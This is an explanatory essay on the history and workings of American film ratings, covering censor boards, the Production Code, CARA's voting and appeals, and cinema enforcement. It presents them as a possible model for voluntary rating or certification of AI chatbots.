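# Hollywood's film ratings as a model for rating AI systems

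## From film censorship to film ratings

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), called the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) until 2019, is the trade body of the large American film studios and has rated films since 1 November 1968. Its Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) gives each film submitted by a producer one of five ratings, from G for general audiences to NC-17 for adults only, to help parents decide whether to let a child see it. The MPA runs the system with the cinema owners' trade body, Cinema United, formerly the National Association of Theatre Owners. The law does not require producers to submit their films, or cinemas to follow the ratings. CARA had rated nearly 30,000 films by 2018, according to the MPAA's own history of the system, *"G" Is for Golden* (2018).

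People now cite film ratings in debates about artificial intelligence because the ratings inform the public without government licensing. American states have begun to pass differing laws on chatbots, which Frazier's ProMarket essay *A Voluntary AI Rating System Can Balance Innovation and Consumer Protection* likens to the local film restrictions of the 1960s. The essay proposes a voluntary rating as the remedy.

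### The censor boards

Chicago set up the first local censor board in 1907 and put the police in charge of it. Pennsylvania created the first state board in 1911, though a funding delay let Ohio's board start work sooner. By 1926 seven states and more than 100 cities had boards. The boards agreed on very little, so studios had to let several versions of the same film circulate. Pennsylvania's censors objected even to references to pregnancy, New York's cut a scene of a chimpanzee getting its diaper changed, and Chicago's police banned an educational film about dances such as the tango.

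Ohio law, for example, required a distributor to show each film to a board of censors and pay a fee before any cinema received it. The board could pass only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character", and the state penalised every showing of an unapproved film. A distributor sued, arguing that the law violated the free speech clause of Ohio's constitution and left the censors with no standard beyond their own taste. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). It held that showing films was "a business pure and simple" and not part of the press, and it trusted that experience would give vague words like "moral" a definite meaning.

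That remained the law for 37 years. The case that changed it began when New York's censors licensed *The Miracle*, an Italian film. After hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against the film, the state's Board of Regents watched it, judged it "sacrilegious" and ordered the education commissioner to withdraw the licence. In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), known as the *Miracle* decision, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects films. The justices reasoned that newspapers and books are also sold for profit, so the profit motive could not exclude films from that protection. They accepted that films might have a greater capacity for evil, particularly among the young, and that this might affect how far a community could go in controlling them, but said it could not justify almost unlimited censorship. The Court's ruling on censorship was narrow. A state could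 not ban a film as sacrilegious, but the Court left open whether it could censor films under a clearly drawn obscenity law.

The boards survived, but the next successful challenge was to their procedure. A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without first sending it to the Maryland State Board of Censors. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Maryland set the board no deadline, kept a rejected film off the screen during any appeal, and left the exhibitor to start the lawsuit and bear the burden of proof. The Court did not object to advance submission itself. In the only reported case that indicated how long a challenge took, the first court decision came after four months and the film was finally cleared after six. Few cinemas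 had enough money at stake in one film to sue, and a distributor could show it in another state instead, so the censor's decision tended to stand.

The Court therefore required the censor to prove that the film fell outside constitutional protection, and to either license it or go to court within a short fixed period. The courts then had to decide promptly. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, every state that censored films, except Maryland, stopped within two years. Maryland rewrote its law and continued censoring films until 1981. The last city board, in Dallas, closed in 1993.

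The courts were mostly responsible for the breakdown of the censor boards. *Motion Picture Ratings in the United States*, which Richard Mosk wrote while he was chairman of CARA, says the rating system led to it. But most of the surviving state boards had stopped by 1967, a year before any film carried a rating, and many city ordinances were already dormant in 1965. The danger that remained in 1968 was a new kind of law that dealt only with children.

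### The Production Code

Long before the courts acted, the studios had tried to satisfy the censors in advance. Digital History's *Film Censorship* reports that 22 state legislatures considered censorship bills in 1922. That year the studios founded the body that later became the MPA and made Will Hays, a former postmaster general, its president. Hays published a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" in 1927. The members adopted a full Production Code in March 1930, but it had little force for four years. In 1934 the association created the Production Code Administration, under Joseph Breen, and required every member's film to obtain a certificate of approval before release, with a $25,000 fine for violations. Breen's office issued 26,808 written opinions interpreting the Code between 1934 and 1938, according to the magazine Filmindia (1940).

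The first principle of the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *Motion Picture Production Code of 1930* was that no film should lower the moral standards of those who saw it. Its detailed rules barred films from justifying revenge in modern times, showing how a safe-cracker works, or presenting the drug trade at all. The Code also banned nudity, scenes of childbirth and any romance between black and white characters. Clergymen could not be comic figures or villains. Later amendments listed unacceptable words, from "whore" to "nerts" and "hold your hat". Breen used a rule on respect for other nations to shut down several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War.

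The drafters reasoned that books reach particular readers, whereas films reach "every class of society", including children, and that cinemas could not easily restrict a film to a selected group. They considered "Adults Only" showings in ordinary cinemas but judged them only partly effective. Since they assumed that audiences could not be reliably sorted, every film had to be suitable for everyone. The 1968 ratings rest on the opposite assumption, that box-office staff can sort the audience.

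Mosk points to cinema ownership to explain why studios obeyed the Code for so long, which the fine does not explain. The companies that had agreed to the Code also showed many of the films. According to EBSCO's *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters*, five studios (Paramount, Warner Bros., Loew's, Twentieth Century-Fox and RKO) owned 70 percent of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. First-run cinemas showed films when they were new, and the justices later called them "the cream of the exhibition business". A producer had little hope of getting a film into them without the Code's seal of approval.

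Antitrust law broke that arrangement. A federal court found that the studios had conspired to fix prices and monopolise both distribution and cinemas, and in 1948 the Supreme Court upheld those findings. The settlements that followed forced the five to give up either their distribution business or their cinemas, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Paramount Decrees* explains. In the 1948 opinion, *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.*, the justices also remarked that films are part of the press protected by the First Amendment. They ruled on that point four years later, in the *Miracle* case.

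Independent cinemas could now book what they liked. In 1953 Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* became one of the first major American films to be released without a seal. *Some Like It Hot*, with its cross-dressing, gambling and innuendo, was among the biggest hits of 1959. It is hard to say how much the sale of the cinemas contributed to the Code's decline. The *Miracle* ruling came only a year before Preminger's film, and *The Rise of the Rating System* also lists competition from television and more explicit foreign films among the causes. Those pressures gave studios a reason to defy the Code, and independent cinemas were free to show the films that did.

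### Two films in 1966

Jack Valenti, until then an aide to President Lyndon Johnson, became president of the association in May 1966 and faced the problem within weeks. The dialogue in Warner Bros.' *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* included the word "screw" and the phrase "hump the hostess". In *How It All Began*, Valenti describes three hours of talks with studio head Jack Warner that ended with "screw" cut and "hump the hostess" kept. He thought it was wrong for grown men to spend their time this way, and he expected more such disputes.

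Michelangelo Antonioni's *Blowup* did more damage. The Code office refused it a seal because of its nudity, and Valenti backed the refusal. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer then released the film through a subsidiary, although the association's members had agreed not to distribute films without a seal. The association's sanction had failed against one of its own members. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* recounts that the association had already watered down the Code in 1966 and let the office label some films "suggested for mature audiences". The label was a small rating system, but the office could still refuse to approve a film.

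### The launch of the ratings

Fear of government control was at least as strong a motive for the ratings system as the dislike of censorship that Valenti, its founder, emphasizes in his account. A church representative who attended a planning session in 1968 recalled in The Christian Century that Valenti told industry leaders to adopt a voluntary system or become trapped under state and local legal controls. In April of that year, the Supreme Court had indicated that states and cities could keep children from films that adults were free to see. The Christian Century also reported that the ruling gave Valenti a stronger argument with the studio heads and cinema owners he was asking to limit their own audiences.

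Over five months he spent more than 100 hours in meetings with cinema owners, film importers, guilds, unions, critics and religious organisations. His original plan had three ratings and would have let parents take a child to any film. The cinema owners wanted a fourth category, for adults only, because they feared legal trouble in their own towns. Their fear had grounds, because in the Maryland case the state had prosecuted the man who ran the cinema. The system therefore began on 1 November 1968 with four ratings: G for general audiences, M for mature audiences, R for restricted (under-16s only with a parent or guardian) and X (no one under 16). One of 75 leading cinema companies refused to use it.

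The change from the Code to ratings was smaller in practice than on paper. According to *The Rise of the Rating System* (2019), the men who ran the new rating office were the same censors who had enforced the Code. It gives an estimate that an X rating cut attendance by 50 percent and an R by 20 percent, so producers and directors still had good reason to consult these men.

The association has since renamed two of the categories and added one.

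| Rating | Full name | Whom cinemas admit | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | General Audiences | All ages | 1968 |
| PG | Parental Guidance Suggested | All ages; some material may not suit children | 1968 as M, 1970 as GP, PG since 1972 |
| PG-13 | Parents Strongly Cautioned | All ages; some material may not suit children under 13 | 1984 |
| R | Restricted | Under-17s only with a parent or adult guardian | 1968; age limit 16 until 1970 |
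| NC-17 | Adults Only | No one aged 17 or under | 1990, in place of X |

The association added PG-13 after parents complained about *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a PG film in which a priest pulls a beating heart from a man's chest. Its director, Steven Spielberg, suggested a category between PG and R. NC-17 replaced X, which the association had never registered as a trademark, so any producer could use it and pornographers had adopted it. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted Valenti's hope of a return to the days of *Midnight Cowboy*, a major studio film that had carried an X. In the same year, the raters began to give R-rated films a rating descriptor, a short phrase that names the content behind the rating.

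### Rating, certification and licence

Films were judged in several ways over this history, and *Blowup* was judged, or nearly judged, in each of them. People who propose one of these methods for AI sometimes describe another.

A licence is permission that the law requires before anyone may sell or use a product. A cinema in Maryland needed one from the state board to show *Blowup*. A certification is an assessor's statement that a product or firm meets a set standard. The Production Code seal was a certification. *Blowup* failed to meet its standard, but MGM could still lawfully release the film. A rating is a published judgement that places a product on a scale and leaves the decision to buyers or sellers. If *Blowup* had been released two years later, the raters could have given it a restrictive letter rating, but there was no longer a standard it could fail.

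A companion chatbot for teenagers could be licensed, certified or rated. If a state forbade the developer to offer it until an agency approved it, the approval would be a licence. If a testing firm checked it against a published child-safety standard and announced that it had passed, that would be a certification, and the developer could still sell the chatbot without one. If the firm placed it on an age scale, for example at "13 and over", that would be a rating, and parents and app stores would decide how to act on it.

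Self-regulation means that an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. The term covers any form of judgement, so it includes both the Production Code, which certified films, and the ratings system, which rates them. Chatbot companies would be regulating themselves if they wrote the child-safety standard and set up the testing firm. Government can still supervise a self-regulatory body. An essay in Lawfare recommends that AI follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police their own trade under federal oversight.

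Frazier calls his scheme a rating system, but one of his suggested labels, "expert-verified for legal or medical contexts", would be a certification. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) explicitly proposes certification. Private bodies authorised by government would certify the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Certification would be voluntary, unlike a licence, but it would give developers a legal benefit that neither the Code seal nor a film rating gave studios.

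## How a film gets its rating

Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City* went through nearly every stage of the rating process in early 2023. In February CARA listed the film as rated R and noted that its distributor, Focus Features, intended to appeal. In April the Appeals Board, a panel of mostly studio and cinema representatives, lowered the rating to PG-13. CARA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) set out the steps between the application and the final certificate.

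### Submission and fee

Focus had to submit the film because Focus belongs to Universal, an MPA member, and members must submit every film that they or their subsidiaries release in American cinemas. Independent companies can choose whether to submit their films, and they can decline a rating they dislike and release the film unrated. Most submissions now come from independents. The MPAA reported that they submitted 75 percent of the films CARA rated in 2017, up from 47 percent in 1969.

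Submission fees pay for the whole rating operation. The fee depends on what the film cost to make and who submits it. Under the schedule in CARA's *Film Submissions for Ratings*, a company that helped to make or finance the film pays from $3,150 for a film that cost less than $500,000 to $27,000 for one that cost more than $75 million. A small distributor that only bought a low-budget film pays between $2,600 and $7,500, and the fee for a short is $800. Joan Graves, who chaired CARA in 2018, said the scale meant that "the little guys pay much less than the bigger guys". They pay less in dollars but more as a share of the film's cost. The $3,150 fee is more than 0.6 percent of the cost of a film in the cheapest class, while the $27,000 fee is less than 0.04 percent of the cost of one in the most expensive class.

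A filmmaker can ask CARA's filmmaker liaison for advice on a script or individual scenes long before this point, but the raters do not consider that advice when they vote. CARA will sometimes screen an unfinished film too. The applicant lists what is missing, such as visual effects, and states the rating it is aiming for. The raters can then give a tentative rating, which they may change after seeing the finished film.

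### Parents as raters

CARA uses parents as raters, not critics or child psychologists. Raters must have a child aged 5 to 15 when they join. They can serve for up to seven years, but must leave once their youngest child turns 21. They may have no other connection with the entertainment industry. Graves found raters at school parents' meetings, doctors' offices and hair salons, and her 2018 board included a chiropractor, a special education assistant and a former telephone company employee. The board has eight to 13 members.

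CARA withholds most raters' names so that filmmakers and campaigners cannot lobby them. It identifies only the chair and the senior raters, who lead the discussions and deal with filmmakers. Senior raters are exempt from the seven-year limit on service. Scott Young, a former member quoted by Deseret News, spent more than 30 years on the board.

The raters must choose the rating that "would best reflect the opinion of most American parents" about whether the film suits their children. Each vote is therefore a prediction of what most parents think. A rater who would happily show a film to a 12-year-old should still vote for an R if most parents would want one. To help raters make this prediction, CARA trains them on parents' standards and commissions surveys. In April, the MPA (2026) published the latest survey, which covered 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16. Kelly McMahon, CARA's current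 chair, said such findings help CARA adjust the ratings to parents' concerns.

Under this standard, a film's artistic quality and social value do not count. CARA rated *Bully*, a 2012 documentary about bullying in American schools, R for "some language". Its distributor, The Weinstein Company, argued that the rating would stop middle and high schools from showing the film to the pupils it might help most, according to TheWrap's *Weinstein Company Loses ‘Bully’ Rating Appeal*. The distributor may well have been right, but the raters had to judge how most parents would regard the language.

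CARA also gives raters a description of what usually belongs in each category. It published a much more detailed version for parents in late 2025. The table combines the main thresholds in the rules with those in CARA's *Ratings Guide*.

| Content | PG | PG-13 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Mild, usually with no lasting harm on screen | Some realism or frequent scenes, but generally not both | More realistic, with visible injuries |
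| Nudity | Brief and never sexual | Brief or infrequent, generally not sexual | May be sexual or full-frontal |
| Drug use | None | Any use normally requires at least this rating | Drug abuse |
| Harsh sexual words | None | Normally one, as an expletive | More than one, or any in a sexual sense |

A mature theme cannot by itself push a film above PG-13, although scenes that depict it can. Raters can disagree about how to apply most of the other entries, such as whether violence is "realistic" or nudity "brief". They consider the whole film, so the same shot can lead to different ratings in a comedy and a thriller.

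### The vote and the descriptor

At least five raters watch the whole film, including the credits, McMahon explained in NBC Los Angeles' *How Many F-Bombs Trigger an R Rating?*. One of them must be a senior rater. Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot immediately afterwards, before any discussion, so that a forceful colleague can't sway the first vote. The senior rater then announces the result and asks the others how strongly they feel and what influenced them.

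A simple majority decides the rating, so three parents on a panel of five can give a film an R. CARA tries to use an odd number of raters, and the chair breaks any tie. Each rater then completes a final ballot listing the content that required the rating. The chair or the senior rater works with the panel to turn those ballots into the rating descriptor.

The descriptor covers only content strong enough to earn the rating, so it can be misleading as a list of what is in the film. *Asteroid City* was first rated R for "brief graphic nudity" alone. After the appeal, CARA (2023) announced a PG-13 for "brief graphic nudity, smoking, and some suggestive material". The smoking had been in the film all along, but parents saw no mention of it under the stricter rating because it had not caused the R.

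CARA tells the distributor the rating within a day or two. If the distributor accepts it, CARA issues a certificate within another 48 hours and posts the rating on its website the following week. A distributor that disagrees may still have to accept the rating before appealing, because the Appeals Board hears only appeals against certified ratings. The Weinstein Company did this in 2010 with *Blue Valentine*, a drama about a failing marriage. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Blue Valentine’ ratings war (of words) continues* (2010) mocked the company's press release, which said it accepted the film's NC-17 "in Order to Appeal It".

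### Counting expletives

Only one rule requires the raters to count. A film that uses one of the "harsher sexually-derived words" once, as an expletive, must start at PG-13 or above. A second use requires an R, as does a single use in a sexual sense.

The raters can override the rule by a special vote if two-thirds of them believe that most parents would accept a PG-13, because of the context or because the words are hard to notice. On a panel of five, that takes four votes instead of the usual three. McMahon said the exceptions usually involve a word repeated in quick succession or spoken in an emotional scene, and that a film with more than three uses would probably not stay at PG-13. The *Ratings Guide* similarly allows one use and "possibly one or two more". CARA can also reclassify a word. It used to treat a compound beginning with "mother" as sexual but now treats it as an ordinary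 expletive, so a PG-13 film may use it once.

Filmmakers can check the count in the script. John Fithian, then head of the cinema owners' association, said Harvey Weinstein knew from the start that the language in *Bully* would get the film an R. Fithian also said that about 70 percent of American parents thought such language deserved an R. If that figure is right, the count usually matches the parental standard, and the special vote is for films where it does not.

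### Cutting a film to fit

A filmmaker who wants a milder rating can edit the film and send it back. McMahon said most filmmakers who are unhappy with their rating do this. The senior rater explains how to reach the target rating, and the filmmaker resubmits either the whole film or only the relevant scenes. CARA charges nothing extra for resubmission, though a new rating for a film it has already certified costs $2,700. The raters may watch several versions, and the chair can space out the screenings so that the raters do not become desensitized to the material.

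Many directors have little choice about making cuts, because their contracts require a particular rating. *Midsommar* (2019) and *The King's Man* (2021) both came down from NC-17 to R after editing. Some of the haggling that Valenti found demeaning in 1966 therefore continues, although a director who refuses to cut now gets a stricter rating instead of no seal.

### The appeal hearing

An appeal costs 10 percent of the original fee, with a minimum of $250. The distributor must file within 25 business days of certification and at least 25 business days before the film's release. It can ask only for the next rating down, so a film with an NC-17 can become an R but not a PG-13. Each version gets one appeal, and a film gets no more than two in all.

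Most of the people who hear the appeal come from the industry. Each MPA member company can name three representatives, and so can each of up to eight cinema companies. Independent film companies and a few outside organisations with knowledge of parents' standards may also have seats. Anyone whose company has an interest in the film cannot take part.

The hearing begins with a screening of the same version that the raters saw. The filmmaker's side and CARA each have 15 minutes to speak and 10 minutes to reply. The filmmaker may compare the film with others that CARA has rated, but must name them three business days in advance, and the board members are warned that such comparisons can mislead. Neither side may mention how the rating will affect the film's earnings or how other countries have classified it. The ban on discussing earnings is particularly important because the board members sell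 films and cinema tickets, yet are supposed to decide what parents would think.

After questions, both sides leave. The members discuss the film and vote by secret ballot, with one vote per company, however many representatives it sent. A member may vote to overturn the rating only if it was "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with CARA's standards for that category. The appeal succeeds only if two-thirds of those voting agree.

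An appeal normally needs a panel of at least nine members, including at least three from the MPA side and three from the cinema side. The filmmaker must win at least two-thirds of the votes, so if all nine members vote, the filmmaker needs six and four are enough to keep the rating. If two of the nine represent the same studio, only eight can vote, but the filmmaker still needs six votes, so three are enough to block the appeal. Three votes out of five may have been enough to impose the rating in the first place.

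### Five appeals

*Bully* lost the appeal of its R rating in February 2012. According to The Weinstein Company's *BULLY Loses MPAA Appeal by One Vote, Retains R Rating* (2012), more than half of the panel wanted a PG-13, but they were one vote short of the two-thirds needed. On a panel of nine, that would be a vote of five to four.

Weinstein complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Is the MPAA the real bully in the ratings fight over ‘Bully’?* (2012) that a survey of parents, which Graves had summarised at the hearing, "came out of nowhere" and probably cost him the deciding vote. Graves said she would publish it eventually but gave no date. The survey was relevant to a standard based on parents' opinions, but Weinstein had no chance to examine it. The 2020 rules would not clearly prevent a repeat. An appellant must give three days' notice of any outside material it will present, but the only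 similar notice CARA has to give is of the films it will cite.

The Weinstein Company did not belong to the MPA, so it could release *Bully* unrated. It did so at the end of March, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Weinstein Co. to release 'Bully' documentary without MPAA rating* (2012). Within days the company had a PG-13 for an edited version that still contained three of the expletives. Under the present rules, the raters could allow that only by a special two-thirds vote. Tim Winter of the Parents Television Council, a campaign group that had defended the original R, objected that going from one use to three "essentially removes the yardstick altogether". He was right that the compromise made the rule less predictable, because a filmmaker can plan around a limit of one use but can't know in advance whether the raters will vote to allow three.

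*Blue Valentine* had a much easier hearing in December 2010. The raters had given it an NC-17 for a "scene of explicit sexual content". A panel of 14 heard the appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Blue Valentine’ wins MPAA appeal, will be released as an R-rated film* (2010), and the filmmakers did not have to change the scene. The two-thirds rule required ten votes, but the decision was unanimous, according to Filmmaker Magazine's *“Blue Valentine” NC-17 Rating Overturned*. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the new R was for "strong graphic sexual content, language, and a beating".

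A unanimous reversal may mean that the raters made an obvious mistake, or that people who work in film are less troubled by a sex scene than the parents they are supposed to speak for. The proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

At the *Asteroid City* hearing on 19 April 2023, Anderson and Kiska Higgs, Focus's head of production, spoke for the film and McMahon defended the R. The board overturned the rating. The decision does not seem to have changed the general standard, since CARA's guide still places "graphic" nudity in R or NC-17, except for some artwork. Another filmmaker could mention *Asteroid City* as a comparison, but would have no published reasoning to rely on.

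Kevin Smith expected a PG-13 for *The 4:30 Movie*, a comedy about teenagers at the cinema. The raters gave it an R for sexual content because of references in the dialogue, according to JoBlo's *Kevin Smith’s The 4:30 Movie earns an R rating for sexual content*. Smith had already won appeals for *Clerks*, *Jersey Girl* and *Zack and Miri Make a Porno*, but the board upheld this R on 20 March 2024. In JoBlo's *Kevin Smith loses MPAA battle over The 4:30 Movie’s R rating*, he recalled CARA's side conceding that "we had a hard time coming up with the rating". The hearing was closed, and this is only Smith's account. Even if it is accurate, the concession would not have helped him much, because the board can overturn only a clear error, and a rating that the raters found difficult to settle is probably borderline.

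A distributor needs two-thirds of the appeals board's votes to overturn a rating, so a tied vote leaves the rating in place. That happened to the horror film *Infinity Pool* in October 2022, when CARA announced that the board had upheld its NC-17.

### How many films go to appeal

CARA (2024) put its annual workload at 500 to 600 films, usually with fewer than five appeals. These round figures need some caution because CARA (2017) gave 800 to 900 films a year, but the MPAA later counted 563 for 2017. Five of those films went to appeal and one won. By August 2026, CARA had listed no appeal ruling since *The 4:30 Movie*.

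From November 1968 to September 2018, distributors appealed 428 of 29,791 ratings (1.4 percent) and won 165 of those appeals (39 percent). That success rate is high given the two-thirds requirement, though distributors presumably appeal when they think they have a good case. Appeals peaked at 18 in 1984, when PG-13 was new. McMahon attributes the recent decline to CARA working more closely with filmmakers before and after the vote. Many filmmakers who disagree with their ratings cut the film instead of appealing, so the low number of appeals doesn't prove that filmmakers agree with their ratings.

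## Why cinemas and studios follow a rating that no law enforces

A distributor outside the MPA that loses an appeal can release its film unrated, as The Weinstein Company did with *Bully*, but most cinemas refuse to show unrated films.

### The members' duty to submit

MPA members must submit their films for rating. In April 2026 the association had seven members: Disney, Netflix, Paramount, Prime Video & Amazon MGM, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, according to *MPA Chairman and CEO Charles Rivkin Highlights State of the Industry* (Rivkin, 2026). The requirement also covers their parent companies and subsidiaries, so a studio cannot use a subsidiary to get around the rules, as MGM did with *Blowup*.

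CARA's rules define a cinema release as a paid run of at least seven days in a row with ordinary advertising, so the duty does not cover one-night screenings, DVDs or films that go straight to streaming.

The studios imposed the duty to have their films rated on themselves, partly for political reasons. Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, told cinema owners that the ratings had "protected us all" from the scrutiny that social media companies now face over children's safety. Each studio also knows that its main rivals can't gain an advantage over it by releasing an unrated film.

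Up to four independent companies can take on the same duty, in writing, in return for seats on the Appeals Board.

### Cinemas as gatekeepers

Cinemas are gatekeepers, businesses between producer and public that can refuse a product. In 1968, 74 of the 75 largest American cinema companies agreed to use the ratings, so a producer who disliked the system had almost nowhere else to show a film. A cinema that turned teenagers away from an R-rated film also had little reason to worry that a nearby rival would let them in.

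Many chains still refuse to show unrated films, and many publications refuse to advertise them, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. From the start, many cinemas also refused to show NC-17 films, most entertainment media would not take their advertisements, and many large video shops would not stock them. While *Blue Valentine* was rated NC-17 in 2010, its star Ryan Gosling complained that chains such as AMC and Regal did not show such films. People with no art-house cinema nearby might never see them.

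These refusals are business policies, and cinemas make exceptions when they expect to sell a lot of tickets. The horror sequel *Terrifier 3* opened without a rating on 2,514 screens in October 2024. It took $18.3 million in its first weekend and topped the American box office, Boxoffice Pro reported. Mendelson (2024) reports in *'Terrifier 3' Tops $50M* that the film had earned $50.5 million after 24 days, more than any other unrated or NC-17 film in American cinemas before adjusting for inflation. According to the same article, Beyoncé's concert film *Renaissance*, released unrated in 2023, took $34 million.

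Both films had a large following before they opened, which most unrated films lack. *Terrifier 3* also had lucky timing, because ticket sales for the big studio film of the month, *Joker: Folie à Deux*, had collapsed in its second week. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2024) called the weekend "an outlier".

### When a rating is worth having

Suppose an independent company has made a thriller with one very explicit scene. The raters would give the film an NC-17 with the scene and an R without it. The scene attracts viewers, so the company would earn $8,000 per cinema from the uncut film and $7,000 from the cut one. But 1,000 cinemas would show the film with an R, while only 200 would show it unrated and 150 with an NC-17. The rating fee is $10,000, and re-editing the film would cost $90,000. All these figures are invented.

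| Release | Cinemas | Income | Fee and editing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC-17, uncut | 150 | $1,200,000 | $10,000 | $1,190,000 |
| Unrated, uncut | 200 | $1,600,000 | $0 | $1,600,000 |
| R, cut | 1,000 | $7,000,000 | $100,000 | $6,900,000 |

The company should take the R. In general, let S(rated) be the income from the rated version, S(unrated) the income from the unrated one, F the fee and C the cost of the changes. A rating pays when

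S(rated) − S(unrated) > F + C

A rating is worth getting only if the sales lost by staying unrated exceed the fee plus the cost of the changes. Here the company would lose $5.4 million in sales by staying unrated, and it can avoid that loss for $100,000. It would sell more unrated than with an NC-17, so it would not want that rating even if it were free. An MPA member would have to choose between the top and bottom rows of the table.

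The fee has almost no effect on the decision, because even the highest on CARA's schedule, $27,000, is tiny beside the lost sales. The number of cinemas matters far more. The unrated version would need 863 cinemas to do better than the R-rated version, so the company should cut the scene if at least 138 of the 1,000 refuse unrated films. A system like this can therefore work without every cinema's support, if the cuts do little harm to the film's appeal. A director who cares about the scene could count its loss as part of C, but would have to value it at more than $5.3 million to change the decision.

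The example assumes that an unrated film gets into more cinemas than an NC-17 film. Some producers seem to believe this. Out's *9 unrated LGBTQ+ movies and where to watch them* (2026) describes film-makers who skipped the rating system rather than risk an NC-17.

### Should audiences be suspicious of a missing rating?

In theory, producers might disclose what is in their films even if every cinema would show unrated ones. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that all but the worst sellers will therefore disclose.

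*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) illustrates the argument with films whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose that studios hide the quality of every film below 50. Audiences who understand this will expect a hidden film to be worth 25, the average of that group. Any studio with a film worth more than 25 then loses by hiding its quality, so it discloses. The remaining hidden films average 12.5, so studios with films above 12.5 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a film worth 0 stays hidden.

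If disclosure is costly, the process stops before every film is disclosed. Suppose disclosing costs a studio as much as losing c points of quality would, and studios hide every film below some cut-off q. Audiences then value a hidden film at q/2. A studio with a film exactly at the cut-off does equally well by disclosing or hiding it, so q − c = q/2, which gives q = 2c. If disclosure costs 5 points, films below 10 stay hidden.

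The argument carries over to ratings if parents are the buyers and milder films rank higher. Producers of G films would want a rating so that parents did not mistake their films for something stronger. Once G films were rated, producers of PG films would want a rating too, and so on down to the most explicit films. This is roughly what happens, since unrated films in cinemas are often those that might have earned an NC-17. But the cinemas' refusals would produce the same pattern even if parents ignored missing ratings.

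Brown and his co-authors found a case where they could study audiences separately from cinemas. Studios normally show films to critics before release, but they sometimes withhold one so that no reviews appear before the opening weekend. Cinemas show these films anyway, so only audiences can penalise studios for withholding them, by staying away. The study covered all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld roughly a tenth of them from critics. The withheld films were mostly poor, averaging 30 out of 100 on the review site Metacritic, and none scored above 67.

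Films that studios withheld from critics earned about 20 to 30 percent more than films that critics had seen, after Brown and colleagues allowed for quality, budget, advertising, stars, genre and other differences. The withheld films would have had no such advantage if audiences had drawn the right conclusion from the withholding. People who saw them rated them about half a point lower out of ten than comparable films, which suggests that they had expected something better. A model of fully rational audiences predicted that withheld films would earn 7.5 to 10 percent less. A model in which people think only a step or two ahead, or not at all, came closer to the box-office figures.

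Studios choose which films to withhold from critics and may pick the ones that reviews would hurt most, so the study does not prove that withholding a film makes it earn more. The gain was also too small to be statistically reliable between 2000 and 2005, and became clear only from 2006, when studios began withholding films much more often. A companion study by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), gave a wider range of 10 to 30 percent. Even a 10 percent gain is the opposite of what unravelling predicts. Sellers in other markets often stay silent about quality too, and why they do so is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010).

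Unrated DVDs provide more direct evidence about ratings. Studios often sold an R-rated film on disc in two editions, one with the rating and one with extra footage and no rating. One advertisement described its film as "too hardcore for theaters". *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), a report by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, looked at violent films sold in both editions. Among the 12 best sellers of 2007, the unrated edition outsold the rated one by about eight to one on average.

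Unravelling requires buyers to agree on what is good, but these buyers disagreed. Many took a missing rating as a sign that a film had more of what they wanted. The parents who might have taken it as a warning often knew too little to do so. In the FTC's survey of about 1,000 parents, a third did not know that a film rated in cinemas could come out unrated on DVD. Of those who did know, only 29 percent mentioned that the unrated disc might contain more violence or other adult material.

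Video shops were inconsistent too. Many large outlets objected more to the NC-17 label than to the content, since they refused to sell NC-17 films but sold unrated discs, some of which the FTC thought might have received an NC-17 if submitted for rating.

### Checking ages

An R rating has no effect on a teenager unless cinema staff ask for proof of age, and each refusal loses the cinema a ticket sale. To find out how often sellers refused, the FTC sent 13- to 16-year-olds without a parent to buy tickets, discs and games. The FTC reported that the teenagers visited 899 cinemas and shops in 39 states in 2003. The table shows the percentage who managed to buy each product. M-rated games are for people aged 17 and over, and the labelled CDs carried the music industry's warning about explicit content.

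| Survey | R-rated cinema ticket | R-rated DVD | Unrated DVD | Labelled music CD | M-rated game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 46 | – | – | 85 | 85 |
| 2001 | 48 | – | – | 90 | 78 |
| 2003 | 36 | 81 | – | 83 | 69 |
| 2006 | 39 | 71 | 71 | 76 | 42 |
| 2008 | 35 | 47 | 51 | 56 | 20 |
| 2009 | 28 | 54 | 58 | 72 | 20 |
| 2010–11 | 33 | 38 | 47 | 64 | 13 |
| 2012 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 47 | 13 |

In 2003, cinemas turned away almost two-thirds of the teenagers who tried to see R-rated films, while DVD shops turned away fewer than one in five who tried to buy them. Cashiers asked for the shopper's age in 48 percent of the cinema visits and 19 percent of the DVD visits. The cinema owners' trade body helps to run the rating system, and DVD shops had no such stake in it. This may explain much of the gap, which had nearly closed by 2012.

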